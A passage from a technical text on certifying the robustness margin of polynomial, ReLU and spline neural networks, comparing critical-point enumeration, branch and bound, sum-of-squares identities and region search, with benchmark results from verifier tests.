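For the ellipse with test point (1/2, 0), the equation in λ does not give the two nearest points. It becomes (1/4)/(1 + 2λ)² − 4 = 0, and its only roots, −3/8 and −5/8, correspond to the two ends of the long axis. The nearest points have λ = −1/8, where 1 + 8λ and u₂ are both zero, so dividing u₂ by 1 + 8λ was not valid. This λ is at the end of the range, so a search that finds no root inside the range has to check the ends as well.

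### Weights that lower the count

The parameter discriminant is the set of weights for which the ED degree is lower than its generic value. For a quadratic boundary with at least n hidden units, the generic value is 2n. By Theorem 4.6, the ED degree is below 2n when A has a zero or repeated eigenvalue, or when the determinant of M is zero.

With two inputs, these conditions correspond to parabolas, circles and degenerate boundaries such as crossing lines. A parabola or a degenerate boundary requires one equation to hold among the coefficients of B. A circle requires two, because x₁² and x₂² must have equal coefficients and the x₁x₂ term must be absent. Ordinary training from random starting weights will almost never satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so a lower count is unlikely unless training is deliberately designed to produce it.

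Alexandr and colleagues tested their training penalty on XOR data, in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. The penalty changed the decision boundary from a conic with four critical points to a pair of crossing lines with two.

Two crossing lines suit XOR data well because they can put each corner in its own sector. Another penalty that Alexandr and colleagues suggest favours circles, and it would do badly on the same task. If B defines a circle, the sum of B's values at two opposite corners of a square equals the sum at the other two. B therefore can't be positive at one pair and negative at the other, so no circle classifies all four corners correctly.

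A penalty brings the determinant of M close to zero, but the count is 2 only if the determinant is exactly zero. For example, the boundary defined by B = x₁² − 4x₂² − 10⁻⁶ is almost a pair of crossing lines, but the distance from ξ = (1, 1) still has four critical points on it. Two of them are about 0.001 from the crossing and have multipliers of about ±433, so this boundary can be harder for a solver than an ordinary hyperbola.

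For a network with two inputs and two hidden units there is an exact alternative. In the notation used earlier for one hidden layer, the determinant of M is

α₁α₂β(det W)²,

where W is the 2 × 2 matrix of hidden weights and β is the difference between the two output biases. Giving both classes the same output bias makes it zero without any penalty. If α₁ and α₂ have opposite signs and the rows of W are not parallel, the boundary is then a pair of crossing lines.

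If α₁ and α₂ have the same sign, the boundary shrinks to a single point, and the margin is unstable near such weights. For B = x₁² + 4x₂² + β and ξ = (1, 0), a slightly negative β gives a tiny ellipse and a margin just under 1, while a slightly positive β gives no boundary and an infinite margin. The margin can therefore jump when the weights change, even though it is guaranteed not to jump when the test point moves.

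A determinant of zero can also come from parallel rows of W, which typically give two parallel lines. These lines also have only two critical points, but no singular point. They can solve the XOR task too. For example, when the corners have coordinates 0 or 1, the polynomial (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² − 1/4 is positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative at the other two corners.

A degenerate boundary is less flexible. A pair of lines has four free parameters, one fewer than a general conic, and cannot enclose a class as an oval can. However, the solver has two fewer paths to follow. This halves the number of paths when there are two inputs, but the reduction stays at two as the number of inputs grows. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and a wide layer of squares, making the determinant of M zero lowers the count only from 1,568 to 1,566.

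A large reduction in the number of critical points would require many eigenvalues to coincide or vanish. A sphere, whose eigenvalues are all equal, has two critical points in any number of dimensions, and a layer with h hidden units gives at most h nonzero eigenvalues. Narrowing the hidden layer is simpler because it needs no penalty and makes the lower count exact. But for quadratic boundaries there is little reason to restrict the classifier, because the search over λ finds the nearest point without listing the others.

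## Measured results and other exact methods for polynomial networks

The search over a single λ works only for quadratic boundaries. For higher degrees, the certifier has to compute every critical point. Alexandr and colleagues tested this computation on 160 small problems. Branch and bound and sum-of-squares methods avoid it. Branch and bound cuts the region around the test point into pieces, while sum-of-squares methods use an algebraic identity to prove a lower bound on the distance.

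### Planted counterexamples

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. To test for soundness, one needs inputs that definitely have a counterexample nearby. Following the design of SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark for neural network verifiers, Alexandr and colleagues trained networks to misclassify chosen points. For a radius ε they

1. drew 20 inputs at random from the cube [−1, 1]⁸ and gave each a random label, one of two classes,
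2. moved from ten of these inputs in a random direction, by a distance between 0.98ε and ε, and gave the point they reached the opposite label, and
3. trained a network to classify the 20 inputs correctly and to give the wrong class a lead of at least 0.01 at each planted point.

The networks had one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units with square or cube activations, and the tests used radii of 0.2 and 0.5. "Falsified" in the table means the certifier found the boundary within ε.

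| Hidden units | Activation | ε | Planted inputs falsified | Other inputs falsified | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | square | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.045 |
| 6 | square | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.055 |
| 10 | square | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.033 |
| 10 | square | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.034 |
| 6 | cube | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5.80 |
| 6 | cube | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5.44 |
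| 10 | cube | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4.61 |
| 10 | cube | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4.46 |

The certifier issued no false certificates for the 80 planted inputs. If the 80 results were independent, they would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7% at the usual 95% level. Inputs tested on the same network are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

Of the other 80 inputs, the certifier falsified 34 and certified 46, so it does not falsify everything. The benchmark cannot show whether any of the 34 are false alarms, because the correct answers for these inputs are unknown. They would be easy to check, since the certifier also returns the nearest boundary point, and evaluating the scores slightly beyond that point would normally show the other class scoring higher.

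Some false radii would also pass this test. If the solver missed the nearest critical point but found another within ε, it would still show that the input is not robust. Planting the counterexamples close to the surface of the ball makes this less likely but does not prevent it. A stricter check on the same data would compare the returned radius with the distance to the planted point, which the true radius cannot exceed. If that distance is 0.197 and the certifier returns 0.199, the radius is wrong but still passes the benchmark with ε = 0.2. The benchmark also did not test singular points, since a network with biases, trained from random weights, almost never has a singular boundary.

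### What set the running time

The narrower network was slower in all four comparisons, by 22% to 63%, although it has fewer critical points (189 instead of 765 for cubes). The solver probably starts the same number of paths for both widths. This is an inference, because Alexandr and colleagues do not give the number of paths, but the times help narrow down that number.

They do state that the start system has the same monomials as the target, which is consistent with a polyhedral start. For a cubic boundary with eight inputs, that means 765 paths, or about 6 milliseconds per path for the wider network. A total-degree start would have 19,683 paths, leaving only 0.23 milliseconds for each. The same solver averaged about 14 milliseconds per path in Guillemot and Lairez's benchmark of 1,048,576 paths, so 765 is the more plausible number. If so, 576 of the 765 paths would diverge with six hidden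 units. Divergent paths often take longer to follow than convergent ones, which would explain why the narrower network was slower.

At 6 milliseconds per path, a solver could follow about 100,000 paths in ten minutes. That is enough for a cubic network with 15 inputs and at least 15 hidden units, which has 98,301 critical points. A cubic network with 30 inputs and 30 hidden units has 3.2 billion, and the same solver would need more than 200 days for one test point and one rival class. Both estimates are optimistic, because each path takes longer when there are more unknowns.

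### Test points just outside a boundary

Troxell and colleagues built a benchmark, VeriStress-GT, from inputs at which the network is robust, so any reported counterexample is wrong. One part uses polynomial networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The benchmark measures a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate, so the region to verify is a box extending ε from the test point in each coordinate direction.

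To place a test point close to the boundary, they

1. choose a random line, on which B becomes a polynomial in one variable, and take a real root as a boundary point p, discarding it if the gradient of B is zero there,
2. move every coordinate of p by r = 0.02, upwards if the partial derivative of B is positive and downwards if it is negative, and use the result as ξ, and
3. set ε = r − δ, where δ is a small buffer.

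The box of half-width r around ξ has p as a corner, and near p, B increases along every edge of the box leading away from p. For example, on the parabola x₂ = x₁², the gradient of B = x₂ − x₁² at p = (1, 1) is (−2, 1), so with r = 0.02, ξ is (0.98, 1.02). The box runs from 0.96 to 1 in x₁ and from 1 to 1.04 in x₂. B is zero at p and positive everywhere else in the box. Shrinking the box by δ separates it from p.

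Another branch of the boundary could still enter the box. To check for this, Troxell and colleagues minimise B² over the box from 50 random starting points and discard the test point if any run gets below 10⁻⁶. This search doesn't prove that the box is clear, because all 50 runs could miss a small region where B is zero. The title's "provably robust" therefore does not strictly hold for the polynomial instances, although it does for the parts of the benchmark where robustness follows from the construction. Whether a run falls below the threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the boundary unchanged but multiplies B² by 10,000.

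The algebraic method could not provide the missing proof because a typical instance, with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and degree 10, has about 3 × 10⁹⁵ critical points of the Euclidean distance.

### How general-purpose verifiers did

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 22 of the polynomial instances, with a limit of 360 seconds each. Marabou and nnenum returned errors. α,β-CROWN certified 16 instances, NeuralSAT certified 11, and PyRAT certified none. All the remaining runs timed out, so no verifier reported a false counterexample on these networks.

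A separate experiment tested α,β-CROWN by varying one parameter at a time, starting from 100 inputs, 100 hidden units, degree 10 and a buffer of 0.005. Each setting had five instances, and the time limit was 300 seconds.

| Parameter varied | Values | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50 to 300 | all |
| Hidden units | 50 to 500 | all |
| Degree | even, 2 to 16 | all |
| Degree | 18, 20, 22 | 4, 3 and 2 of 5 |
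| Buffer | 0.001, 0.0001 | 4 and 1 of 5 |

Successful runs took 6 to 10 seconds in every setting. Troxell and colleagues consider the effect of the degree consistent with the ED degree formulas, but the effect of the width is not. Going from 50 to 100 hidden units raises the number of critical points from about 6 × 10⁴⁷ to 3 × 10⁹⁵, yet the mean time rose only from 6.3 to 7.9 seconds, and with 500 units it was 6.8 seconds. A verifier that examines a small box does not have to account for critical points elsewhere on the boundary. The ED degree is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to certify one small radius, even though it determines how hard it is to compute the exact margin by listing critical points.

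The 22 instances also suggest that odd degrees are harder to verify than even ones, which the experiment with even degrees could not show. All four instances of odd degree (17, 19, 19 and 21) timed out on every verifier that could read them, while α,β-CROWN certified all twelve even-degree instances with the same buffer, including one of degree 22. Four instances are too few to be sure, but the curvature of the powers may explain the difference. An even power curves upwards everywhere, so any tangent line bounds it from below. An odd power curves downwards for negative inputs and upwards for positive ones, which makes tight linear bounds harder to find.

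On other parts of the benchmark, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist, many because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when the tested radius was 99.9% of the exact one. Troxell and colleagues also built networks that were not robust at the tested radius, and one popular verifier certified some of them because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed. This error is more dangerous than a false counterexample, and testing only robust instances could not have exposed it.

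### Branch and bound

In 2022, Abad Rocamora and colleagues published VPN, which they describe as the first verification algorithm for polynomial networks. Their networks have no activation functions. Each layer after the first computes new weighted sums of the inputs, multiplies them entry by entry with the previous layer's output, and adds that output to the product. Each of these layers therefore raises the degree by one, whereas a layer that squares its inputs doubles it.

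VPN checks one radius at a time, on a box around ξ, and does this for each rival class. We choose the sign of B so that B is positive at ξ.

1. Search the box by gradient descent for a point where B is zero or negative. If there is one, the network is not robust at this radius.
2. Compute a lower bound on B over the box. If the bound is positive, the box contains no boundary point, and the algorithm discards it.
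3. Otherwise, cut the box in half across its widest side and repeat both steps for each half.

If no boxes remain for any rival, VPN certifies the radius.

The second step is the difficult one, because B can have many local minima. Abad Rocamora and colleagues replace B with

B(x) + α Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the box in coordinate i. Inside the box each product is zero or negative, so the new function never exceeds B. The products also add upward curvature. If α is at least half the size of the most negative eigenvalue that B's matrix of second derivatives has anywhere in the box, the new function is convex. Gradient descent then converges to its global minimum, which is a lower bound on B.

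For the parabola with B = x₂ − x₁² and ξ = (0, 3), the most negative eigenvalue is −2, so α = 1 is enough. When ε = 1, the convex function is x₂ + (x₂ − 3)² − 2. Its minimum is 0.75, which certifies the radius without cutting the box. When ε = 1.3, the minimum is −0.63, so the bound is inconclusive, although B is at least 0.01 throughout the box. Cutting the box at x₂ = 3, and then the lower half at x₂ = 2.35, makes the bound positive on all three pieces. On the lowest piece, the bound equals the true minimum of 0.01.

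A second version of VPN uses a separate αᵢ for each coordinate. On the parabola only x₁ needs a correction, so α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. The convex function for ε = 1.3 becomes x₂ − 1.69, whose minimum is exactly 0.01, so no cutting is necessary.

The lower bound falls short of B's true minimum by at most α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths, so halving every side divides this maximum error by four. But it also splits an n-dimensional box into 2ⁿ boxes. With hundreds of inputs, branch and bound is practical only if it can discard almost all the boxes early.

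To find α, VPN uses interval arithmetic to bound every second derivative over the original box. It then combines the bounds into one matrix and estimates that matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value by repeated multiplication. The largest test inputs were colour photographs with 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 values, so their matrix would have about 760 million entries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore compute the matrix's products with vectors without storing the matrix itself. On three image datasets, they obtained much tighter bounds than with interval arithmetic alone or with DeepT-Fast, an existing method.

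As with homotopy continuation, the guarantee assumes that the numerical steps are exact. Gradient descent that stops slightly early returns a value above the true minimum, and repeated multiplication approaches the eigenvalue from below, which can make α too small. Either error could lead to a false certificate. The first is easy to fix. A convex function lies above its tangent plane at any point, so the plane's minimum over the box is a safe lower bound, and computing it takes one line of arithmetic.

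General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN now apply branch and bound to polynomial networks too, cutting the problem into pieces and bounding the score difference on each. The results for 300 inputs and degree 10 are more recent evidence of what branch and bound can do, but they are for networks with power activations and very small boxes.

### Sums of squares

A sum of squares of polynomials is never negative. Suppose we can find a number t and a polynomial q such that

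‖x − ξ‖² − t + q(x)B(x) = p₁(x)² + … + p_m(x)²

for some polynomials p₁, …, p_m. On the boundary B is zero, so the squared distance there is at least t, and √t is a certified radius if t is positive. For the parabola with ξ = (0, 3), q = 1 and t = 2.75 give

x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² − 2.75 + (x₂ − x₁²) = (x₂ − 2.5)².

This one identity proves that the margin is exactly √2.75. The earlier proof for the ellipse, which uses a single value of λ, is of the same kind.

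A computer can search for such identities. For a fixed degree k, let v(x) be the vector of all monomials of degree at most k. Every sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most k has the form v(x)·Qv(x), where Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching the coefficients on both sides of the identity gives linear equations in the entries of Q, the coefficients of q and the number t. Maximising t under these conditions is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. A larger k allows more identities, so the best bound improves or stays the same.

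The method also works at singular points. For the cusp, with B = x₂² − x₁³ and ξ = (−1, 0), the critical-point equations miss the nearest boundary point, which is at distance 1. The identity above is not enough here, because no choice of q allows a positive t. It becomes enough if we consider only boundary points within some distance R of ξ, which is harmless because points beyond R cannot contradict a radius smaller than R. With R = 1.1, every boundary point satisfies

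‖x − ξ‖² − 0.6 = 2.5(0.4 + x₁ − 2x₁²)² + 10x₁²(1.21 − ‖x − ξ‖²) + 0.4x₁² + 31x₂² + 10x₁²x₂².

Multiplying out both sides and replacing x₁³ with x₂² confirms the identity. At a boundary point within 1.1 of ξ, no term on the right is negative, so the squared distance is at least 0.6. This certifies a radius of √0.6, or about 0.77. By a theorem of Mihai Putinar, identities of higher degree bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1.

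If the search for an identity does badly, the radius is too small, whereas an incomplete list of critical points can make it too large. Semidefinite solvers round their results, so the coefficients on the two sides of the identity match only approximately. The mismatch is easy to bound within distance R, and subtracting that bound from t makes the proof valid again, provided Q has no negative eigenvalues.

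The obstacle is the size of Q. For a cubic boundary the smallest useful k is 2, and Q then has one row for each monomial of degree at most 2. With 8 inputs it has 45 rows, which is a small problem, and with 30 inputs it has 496. With 784 inputs it has 308,505 rows and nearly 50 billion distinct entries, so the method would have to exploit special structure in the network, such as a narrow first layer.

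### Comparing the guarantees

| | All critical points | Branch and bound | Sums of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a complete run | the exact margin, if the list is complete and includes singular points | yes or no for one radius | a lower bound on the margin |
| Distance | Euclidean | largest change to any coordinate | Euclidean in the form above |
| Size | 8 inputs in the timed tests | up to 27,648 inputs in VPN's tests | Q has 496 rows for 30 inputs and a cubic boundary |
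| Result if stopped early | an upper bound on the margin | some regions without boundary points | a weaker lower bound, from a smaller k |

The timings come from different networks, distances and computers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The choice of distance alone can change the radius considerably. For the small quadratic network at (−2, 0), the Euclidean margin is 1.226, but the largest box without a boundary point inside it has a half-width of 0.931. A box of half-width ε contains the ball of radius ε, so 0.931 is also a valid Euclidean radius, about a quarter smaller than the best one. In the other direction, a ball of radius r contains a box of half-width r/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs this turns 1.226 into 0.867, and with 27,648 inputs it would divide the radius by about 166.

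If VPN stops early, it does not determine whether the radius it was checking is safe, but the boxes it has discarded can still certify a radius. These boxes contain no boundary points, so with two classes any ball around ξ that they cover completely is safe, including a Euclidean ball. In the parabola example with ε = 1.3, suppose only the lowest piece, below x₂ = 2.35, is still undecided. The ball of radius 0.65 around (0, 3) does not enter that piece, so 0.65 is a certified radius.

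If an upper bound and a lower bound on the margin are equal, together they prove its exact value, even if neither method could do so alone. For the parabola, a solver that found only one of the two nearest critical points would give an upper bound of √2.75, and the sum-of-squares identity gives the same number as a lower bound. The margin is therefore exactly √2.75, even if the solver missed other solutions.

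## Piecewise classifiers and other distances

The critical-point equations require B to be a single polynomial and distance to be Euclidean. Many classifiers use ReLU activations, which make the scores piecewise linear, and many verifiers measure a perturbation by its maximum norm, the largest change to any coordinate. In both cases, the nearest boundary point still solves a system of polynomial equations, but each rival class has many such systems instead of one.

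### Flat pieces and the edges between them

A hidden unit of a ReLU network is on if its input is positive and off if it is negative. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat walls, inside which the scores are linear and B has the form w·x + b. Each region therefore contains at most one flat piece of boundary per rival, and that piece has at most one critical point, which the linear formula gives.

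The number of regions can be very large. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) cites the classical formula for how many regions m hyperplanes can cut n-dimensional space into. For one hidden layer of 20 units, it gives at most 211 regions with two inputs and at most 2²⁰ (1,048,576) with 20 or more.

The nearest boundary point can also lie on a wall, where the linear formula does not find it. Let B = |x₁| + x₂ and ξ = (0.2, 1). A ReLU network can compute B, because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) and x₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The slope of B changes only at x₁ = 0, so two regions are enough. The boundary is an upside-down V with its tip at the origin.

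- For x₁ ≥ 0, the boundary lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The point of this line nearest to ξ is (−0.4, 0.4), at distance 0.849, but it is in the other region, where B is 0.8 instead of 0.
- For x₁ ≤ 0, the boundary lies on the line x₂ = x₁. The point of this line nearest to ξ is (0.6, 0.6), at distance 0.566, which is again in the wrong region.

The nearest boundary point is the tip, at distance √1.04 ≈ 1.020. A certifier that discarded both projections without checking the tip would report an infinite margin, as happened at the cusp. The tip is the nearest boundary point for a whole region of test points, those with x₂ ≥ |x₁|.

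For flat pieces, one instead minimises the distance over the part of the line or hyperplane inside the region, edges included. This is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly.

### Searching outwards from the test point

Jordan and colleagues' algorithm, GeoCert, visits only the regions it needs:

1. Start in the region that contains ξ. Compute the distance from ξ to each of its walls and boundary pieces, and put them in a queue.
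2. Take the nearest item from the queue. If it is a boundary piece, its distance is the margin.
3. If it is a wall, enter the region behind it, unless the search has already been there. Add that region's walls and boundary pieces to the queue and return to step 2.

In the example, the queue starts with the wall x₁ = 0 at distance 0.2 and the right half of the V at 1.020. Crossing the wall adds the left half, also at 1.020. The next item is a boundary piece, so the margin is 1.020.

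The search cannot miss a boundary point closer than the one it returns. The straight segment from ξ to such a point would cross only walls that are closer still, and the search would already have crossed them all. For the same reason, if the search stops early, the distance of the last item taken from the queue is still a certified radius.

A Lipschitz constant can speed up the search. If B is large at a wall, the boundary must be some distance beyond it. Adding that distance to the wall's priority value in the queue postpones regions that cannot matter yet. In the example, B(ξ) is 1.2 and B changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the search starts with a certified radius of 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.849 instead of 0.2.

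Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7. It took 4.8 seconds per image for a network with 70 hidden units and 21.9 seconds for one with 40. Mixed-integer programming, which gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, found the same margins in 4.0 and 5.8 seconds. On a network that neither method could finish in five minutes, GeoCert's lower bounds were better on every image, partly because the mixed-integer solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

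### Projecting onto the whole hyperplane

GeoCert spends much of its time on quadratic programs. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Leino and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with the linear formula, which a graphics card can apply to many hyperplanes at once. A hyperplane is never further from ξ than the piece of it inside a region, so the algorithm can ignore any hyperplane further from ξ than the radius ε being tested. If the algorithm searches every region it reaches and finds no boundary hyperplane within ε, the network is robust at that radius.

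If the search meets one, the algorithm checks the class at the projection of ξ. If the class is different or there is a tie, the network is not robust. If the class is the same, the projection lies outside the region, and the algorithm returns "unknown".

In the V example with ε = 0.9, both projections land outside their regions, so the method returns "unknown" although the margin is 1.020. A variant that returns a lower bound would give 0.566, just over half the margin. Fromherz and colleagues expected such cases to be less common when there are many input dimensions, because random directions are then almost perpendicular to each other, so the projection tends to land close to the right piece.

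Their tests used ε = 0.25 and 100 handwritten digits per network. With three hidden layers of 20 units, the median time was 0.03 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for GeoCert, and the algorithm returned "unknown" for six images. With three layers of 40 units, it returned "unknown" for 16 images and ran out of time on 27, while GeoCert ran out of time on 75. Continuing the search after an inconclusive projection reduced the 16 unknowns to six, and a linear-programming solver could settle the rest but would take longer.

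### Exact ReLU verification in 2025 and 2026

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, a paper from 2025, still searches across walls to list every linear region that meets a network's zero set. The search starts in one such region and follows the zero set from region to region, so it is guaranteed to find them all only if the zero set is connected. A search for the margin should not start on the boundary, because the piece nearest to ξ may be disconnected from the piece where the search starts. GeoCert avoids this problem by starting at ξ.

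The leading verifiers use branch and bound instead of visiting regions one by one. Their linear lower bounds on B hold across many regions, and each split fixes one ReLU as on or off. In the V example, replacing the two ReLUs in |x₁| with their lower bound of zero gives B ≥ x₂. Without any splitting, this certifies a radius of 1, which is close to the margin of 1.020.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools of this kind, running on graphics cards, again performed best, with α,β-CROWN in first place. They also describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six seven-layer image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks (5%), and on 14% of the tasks for the hardest network. These networks are far larger than those in the tests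 of 2019 and 2020, but each task checks only one radius, in the maximum norm.

To build test cases, Troxell and colleagues compute the exact maximum-norm margin of small ReLU networks by solving one mixed-integer program per rival class and taking the smallest result. The algebraic method also treats each rival class separately, but it solves a polynomial system for each one instead of searching over which ReLUs are on or off.

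The Euclidean case is less advanced. Most fast bounds treat each hidden unit's range separately, which amounts to enclosing a ball in a box. The box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for 784 inputs. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) accounts for how the units vary together, and its bounds can be up to √n times tighter. It uses ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes to enclose the possible values, but these can fit badly because a layer's weights rotate and stretch the set of possible values.

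In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the turned shape instead. On five networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constants, they improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when they added branch and bound. They still call tight, scalable Euclidean verification a significant open challenge.

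### Networks built from splines

A spline is a function made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, learn the shape of each activation during training, often as a spline. With spline activations, B is a polynomial within any region where no activation's input crosses a knot, so one can solve its critical-point equations there and keep the real solutions that lie in the region.

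A nearest point on a wall may need a further system. If g(x) = 0 describes the wall, the equations are

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) + μ∇g(x) = 0, B(x) = 0 and g(x) = 0,

where μ is a second multiplier. Where several walls meet, each adds one equation and one multiplier. These systems are necessary if the activation has a kink at the knot, as the ReLU does at zero.

If the pieces join smoothly, the wall systems are unnecessary. B then has a single gradient at each point of the wall, and where it is nonzero, the boundary crosses the wall without a corner. A nearest point on the wall therefore satisfies the ordinary equations for the regions on both sides. For example, let B = x₂ − ReLU(x₁)² and ξ = (0, 3). The boundary is the line x₂ = 0 for x₁ ≤ 0 and the parabola x₂ = x₁² for x₁ ≥ 0. The wall point (0, 0) is the only critical point of the line and is also a critical point of the parabola. The parabola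 has two others, at x₁ = ±√2.5, but only the positive one is in its region. This is the nearest boundary point, and the margin is √2.75, the same as for the full parabola.

Rounding can push a solution on a wall slightly outside its region, so a certifier should also keep solutions that are just outside.

The number of systems grows quickly. With 8 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 units and 5 knots per activation, there can be about 31 million regions, and each cubic piece can have up to 765 critical points. A GeoCert-style search would need to solve the systems only for regions that come closer to ξ than the nearest boundary point.

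In practice, researchers have so far avoided these polynomial systems. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of KANs as relatively unexplored. Its method replaces each activation with a piecewise linear function and a bound on the error, then uses a mixed-integer solver to compute a guaranteed range for the output over a box of inputs. More pieces reduce the error but slow the solver, so the method gives more pieces to the activations that contribute most to the total error. On KANs with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this gave consistently narrower output ranges than an equal allocation, in roughly the same total time. Applied to the difference between two scores, the method can certify a radius but does not give the exact margin.

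### Even and odd norms

For a whole number p, the p-norm distance from ξ to x is the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − ξᵢ|^p. The Euclidean distance is the case p = 2. For any even p the absolute values are unnecessary, and the critical-point equations remain polynomial:

(xᵢ − ξᵢ)^(p−1) + λ ∂B/∂xᵢ = 0 for every coordinate i, and B(x) = 0.

Kubjas, Kuznetsova and Sodomaco (2021), in *Algebraic degree of optimization over a variety*, call the number of complex critical points for a generic test point the p-norm distance degree. A smooth plane curve of degree d has d(d + p − 2) of them, so an ellipse has four for p = 2 and eight for p = 4. For a general boundary of degree d in n dimensions, the number is at most

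d · [(d − 1)^n − (p − 1)^n] / (d − p) if d and p differ.

For p = 2, this bound is the ED degree of a generic polynomial. Increasing p raises the bound most sharply for quadratic boundaries. With 784 inputs, it is 1,568 for p = 2 and 3⁷⁸⁴ − 1, or about 10³⁷⁴, for p = 4. Narrow layers also help less, because the reduction to fewer dimensions relied on rotating the coordinate axes, which preserves only the Euclidean distance.

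For odd p, |xᵢ − ξᵢ|^p is a different polynomial on each side of ξᵢ, so Kubjas and colleagues solve one system for each choice of signs, 2^(n−1) in all. In their example, the boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 1, the test point is (−0.6, 0.6) and p is 3. The two systems give four real points in total, and the nearest is (−0.508, 0.431), at distance 0.178. This point comes from the system with opposite signs, so solving only the other system would have overestimated the radius.

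### The maximum norm

In the maximum norm, a ball is a box, and a growing box can first touch the boundary on a side, an edge or a corner. If it does so at half-width r, some coordinates of the contact point are at the limit, ξᵢ + r or ξᵢ − r, and the others are free. The partial derivative of B with respect to each free coordinate must be zero. Otherwise one could move the coordinates at the limit slightly towards ξ and adjust the free one to stay on the boundary, which would give a boundary point in a smaller box. The equations are therefore B = 0 and one derivative condition for each free coordinate, with r and the free coordinates as unknowns.

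For the small quadratic network at (−2, 0), there are four systems. Allowing r to be negative covers the opposite sides and corners.

| Contact point | Condition besides B = 0 | Real solutions for r |
|---|---|---|
| (−2 + r, r) | none | 0.931 and 3.069 |
| (−2 + r, −r) | none | 0.945 and 7.055 |
| (−2 + r, x₂) | ∂B/∂x₂ = 0 | 1.254 and 1.946 |
| (x₁, r) | ∂B/∂x₁ = 0 | none |

The smallest value is the half-width of 0.931 given earlier for this network, and the box touches the boundary at its corner (−1.069, 0.931).

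With n inputs there are (3^n − 1)/2 systems, or 3,280 for 8 inputs. The sum of their Bézout bounds limits the number of isolated solutions to (d/2)[(d + 1)^n − (d − 1)^n]. The table compares the limits for 8 inputs.

| Degree of B | Euclidean | p = 4 | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6,560 | 6,560 |
| 3 | 765 | 18,915 | 97,920 |
| 4 | 13,120 | 69,984 | 768,128 |

One advantage of the maximum-norm systems is that they contain no multiplier, so they do not exclude singular points. For the cusp B = x₂² − x₁³ and ξ = (−1, 0), the system for the right-hand side of the box requires 2x₂ = 0 and x₁³ = 0. Its solution is the cusp point, with r = 1, which is not a solution of the Euclidean equations.

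The distance from a point ξ to a flat boundary w·x + b = 0 is easy to compute in any norm. Jordan and colleagues divide |w·ξ + b| by the dual norm of w, which for the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For w = (3, 4), b = 5 and ξ = (2, 1), the distance in the maximum norm is 15/7. GeoCert can therefore handle these norms by changing how it measures the distance to each wall and boundary piece.

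### From a polynomial network to the original

Some activations, such as GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, are neither polynomial nor piecewise linear. One can certify a network that uses them by certifying a polynomial approximation of the network and transferring the result. The same argument applies to a ReLU network and the polynomial network that replaces it for encrypted inference.

Let f₁, …, f_k be the original scores and g₁, …, g_k the polynomial ones. Suppose that |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ η for every class i and every x within distance R of ξ. If c leads a rival c′ by more than 2η in the polynomial network at such an x, then

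f_c(x) ≥ g_c(x) − η > g_c′(x) + η ≥ f_c′(x),

so c also leads c′ in the original network. If this holds for every rival throughout a ball, the original network predicts c everywhere in the ball.

To find the largest such ball, let B = g_c − g_c′ for each rival class c′, and suppose that B(ξ) > 2η. As with rounding errors, one replaces B = 0 with B = 2η in the critical-point equations, then takes the smallest distance from ξ to a critical or singular point over all rivals. The certified radius is the smaller of that distance and R, because the error bound does not hold beyond R.

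If the nearest point with B = −2η lies within R, its distance is an upper bound on the original margin, because c no longer leads c′ at that point in the original network. If the two distances are close, the approximation nearly determines the margin.

The V example shows how this works. Let the original scores be |x₁| + x₂ and 0, with ξ = (0.2, 1) and R = 1. Within this ball x₁ lies between −1.2 and 1.2, where x₁²/1.2 + 0.15 differs from |x₁| by at most 0.15. So η is 0.15, and the equation B = 2η becomes

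x₂ + x₁²/1.2 + 0.15 = 0.3.

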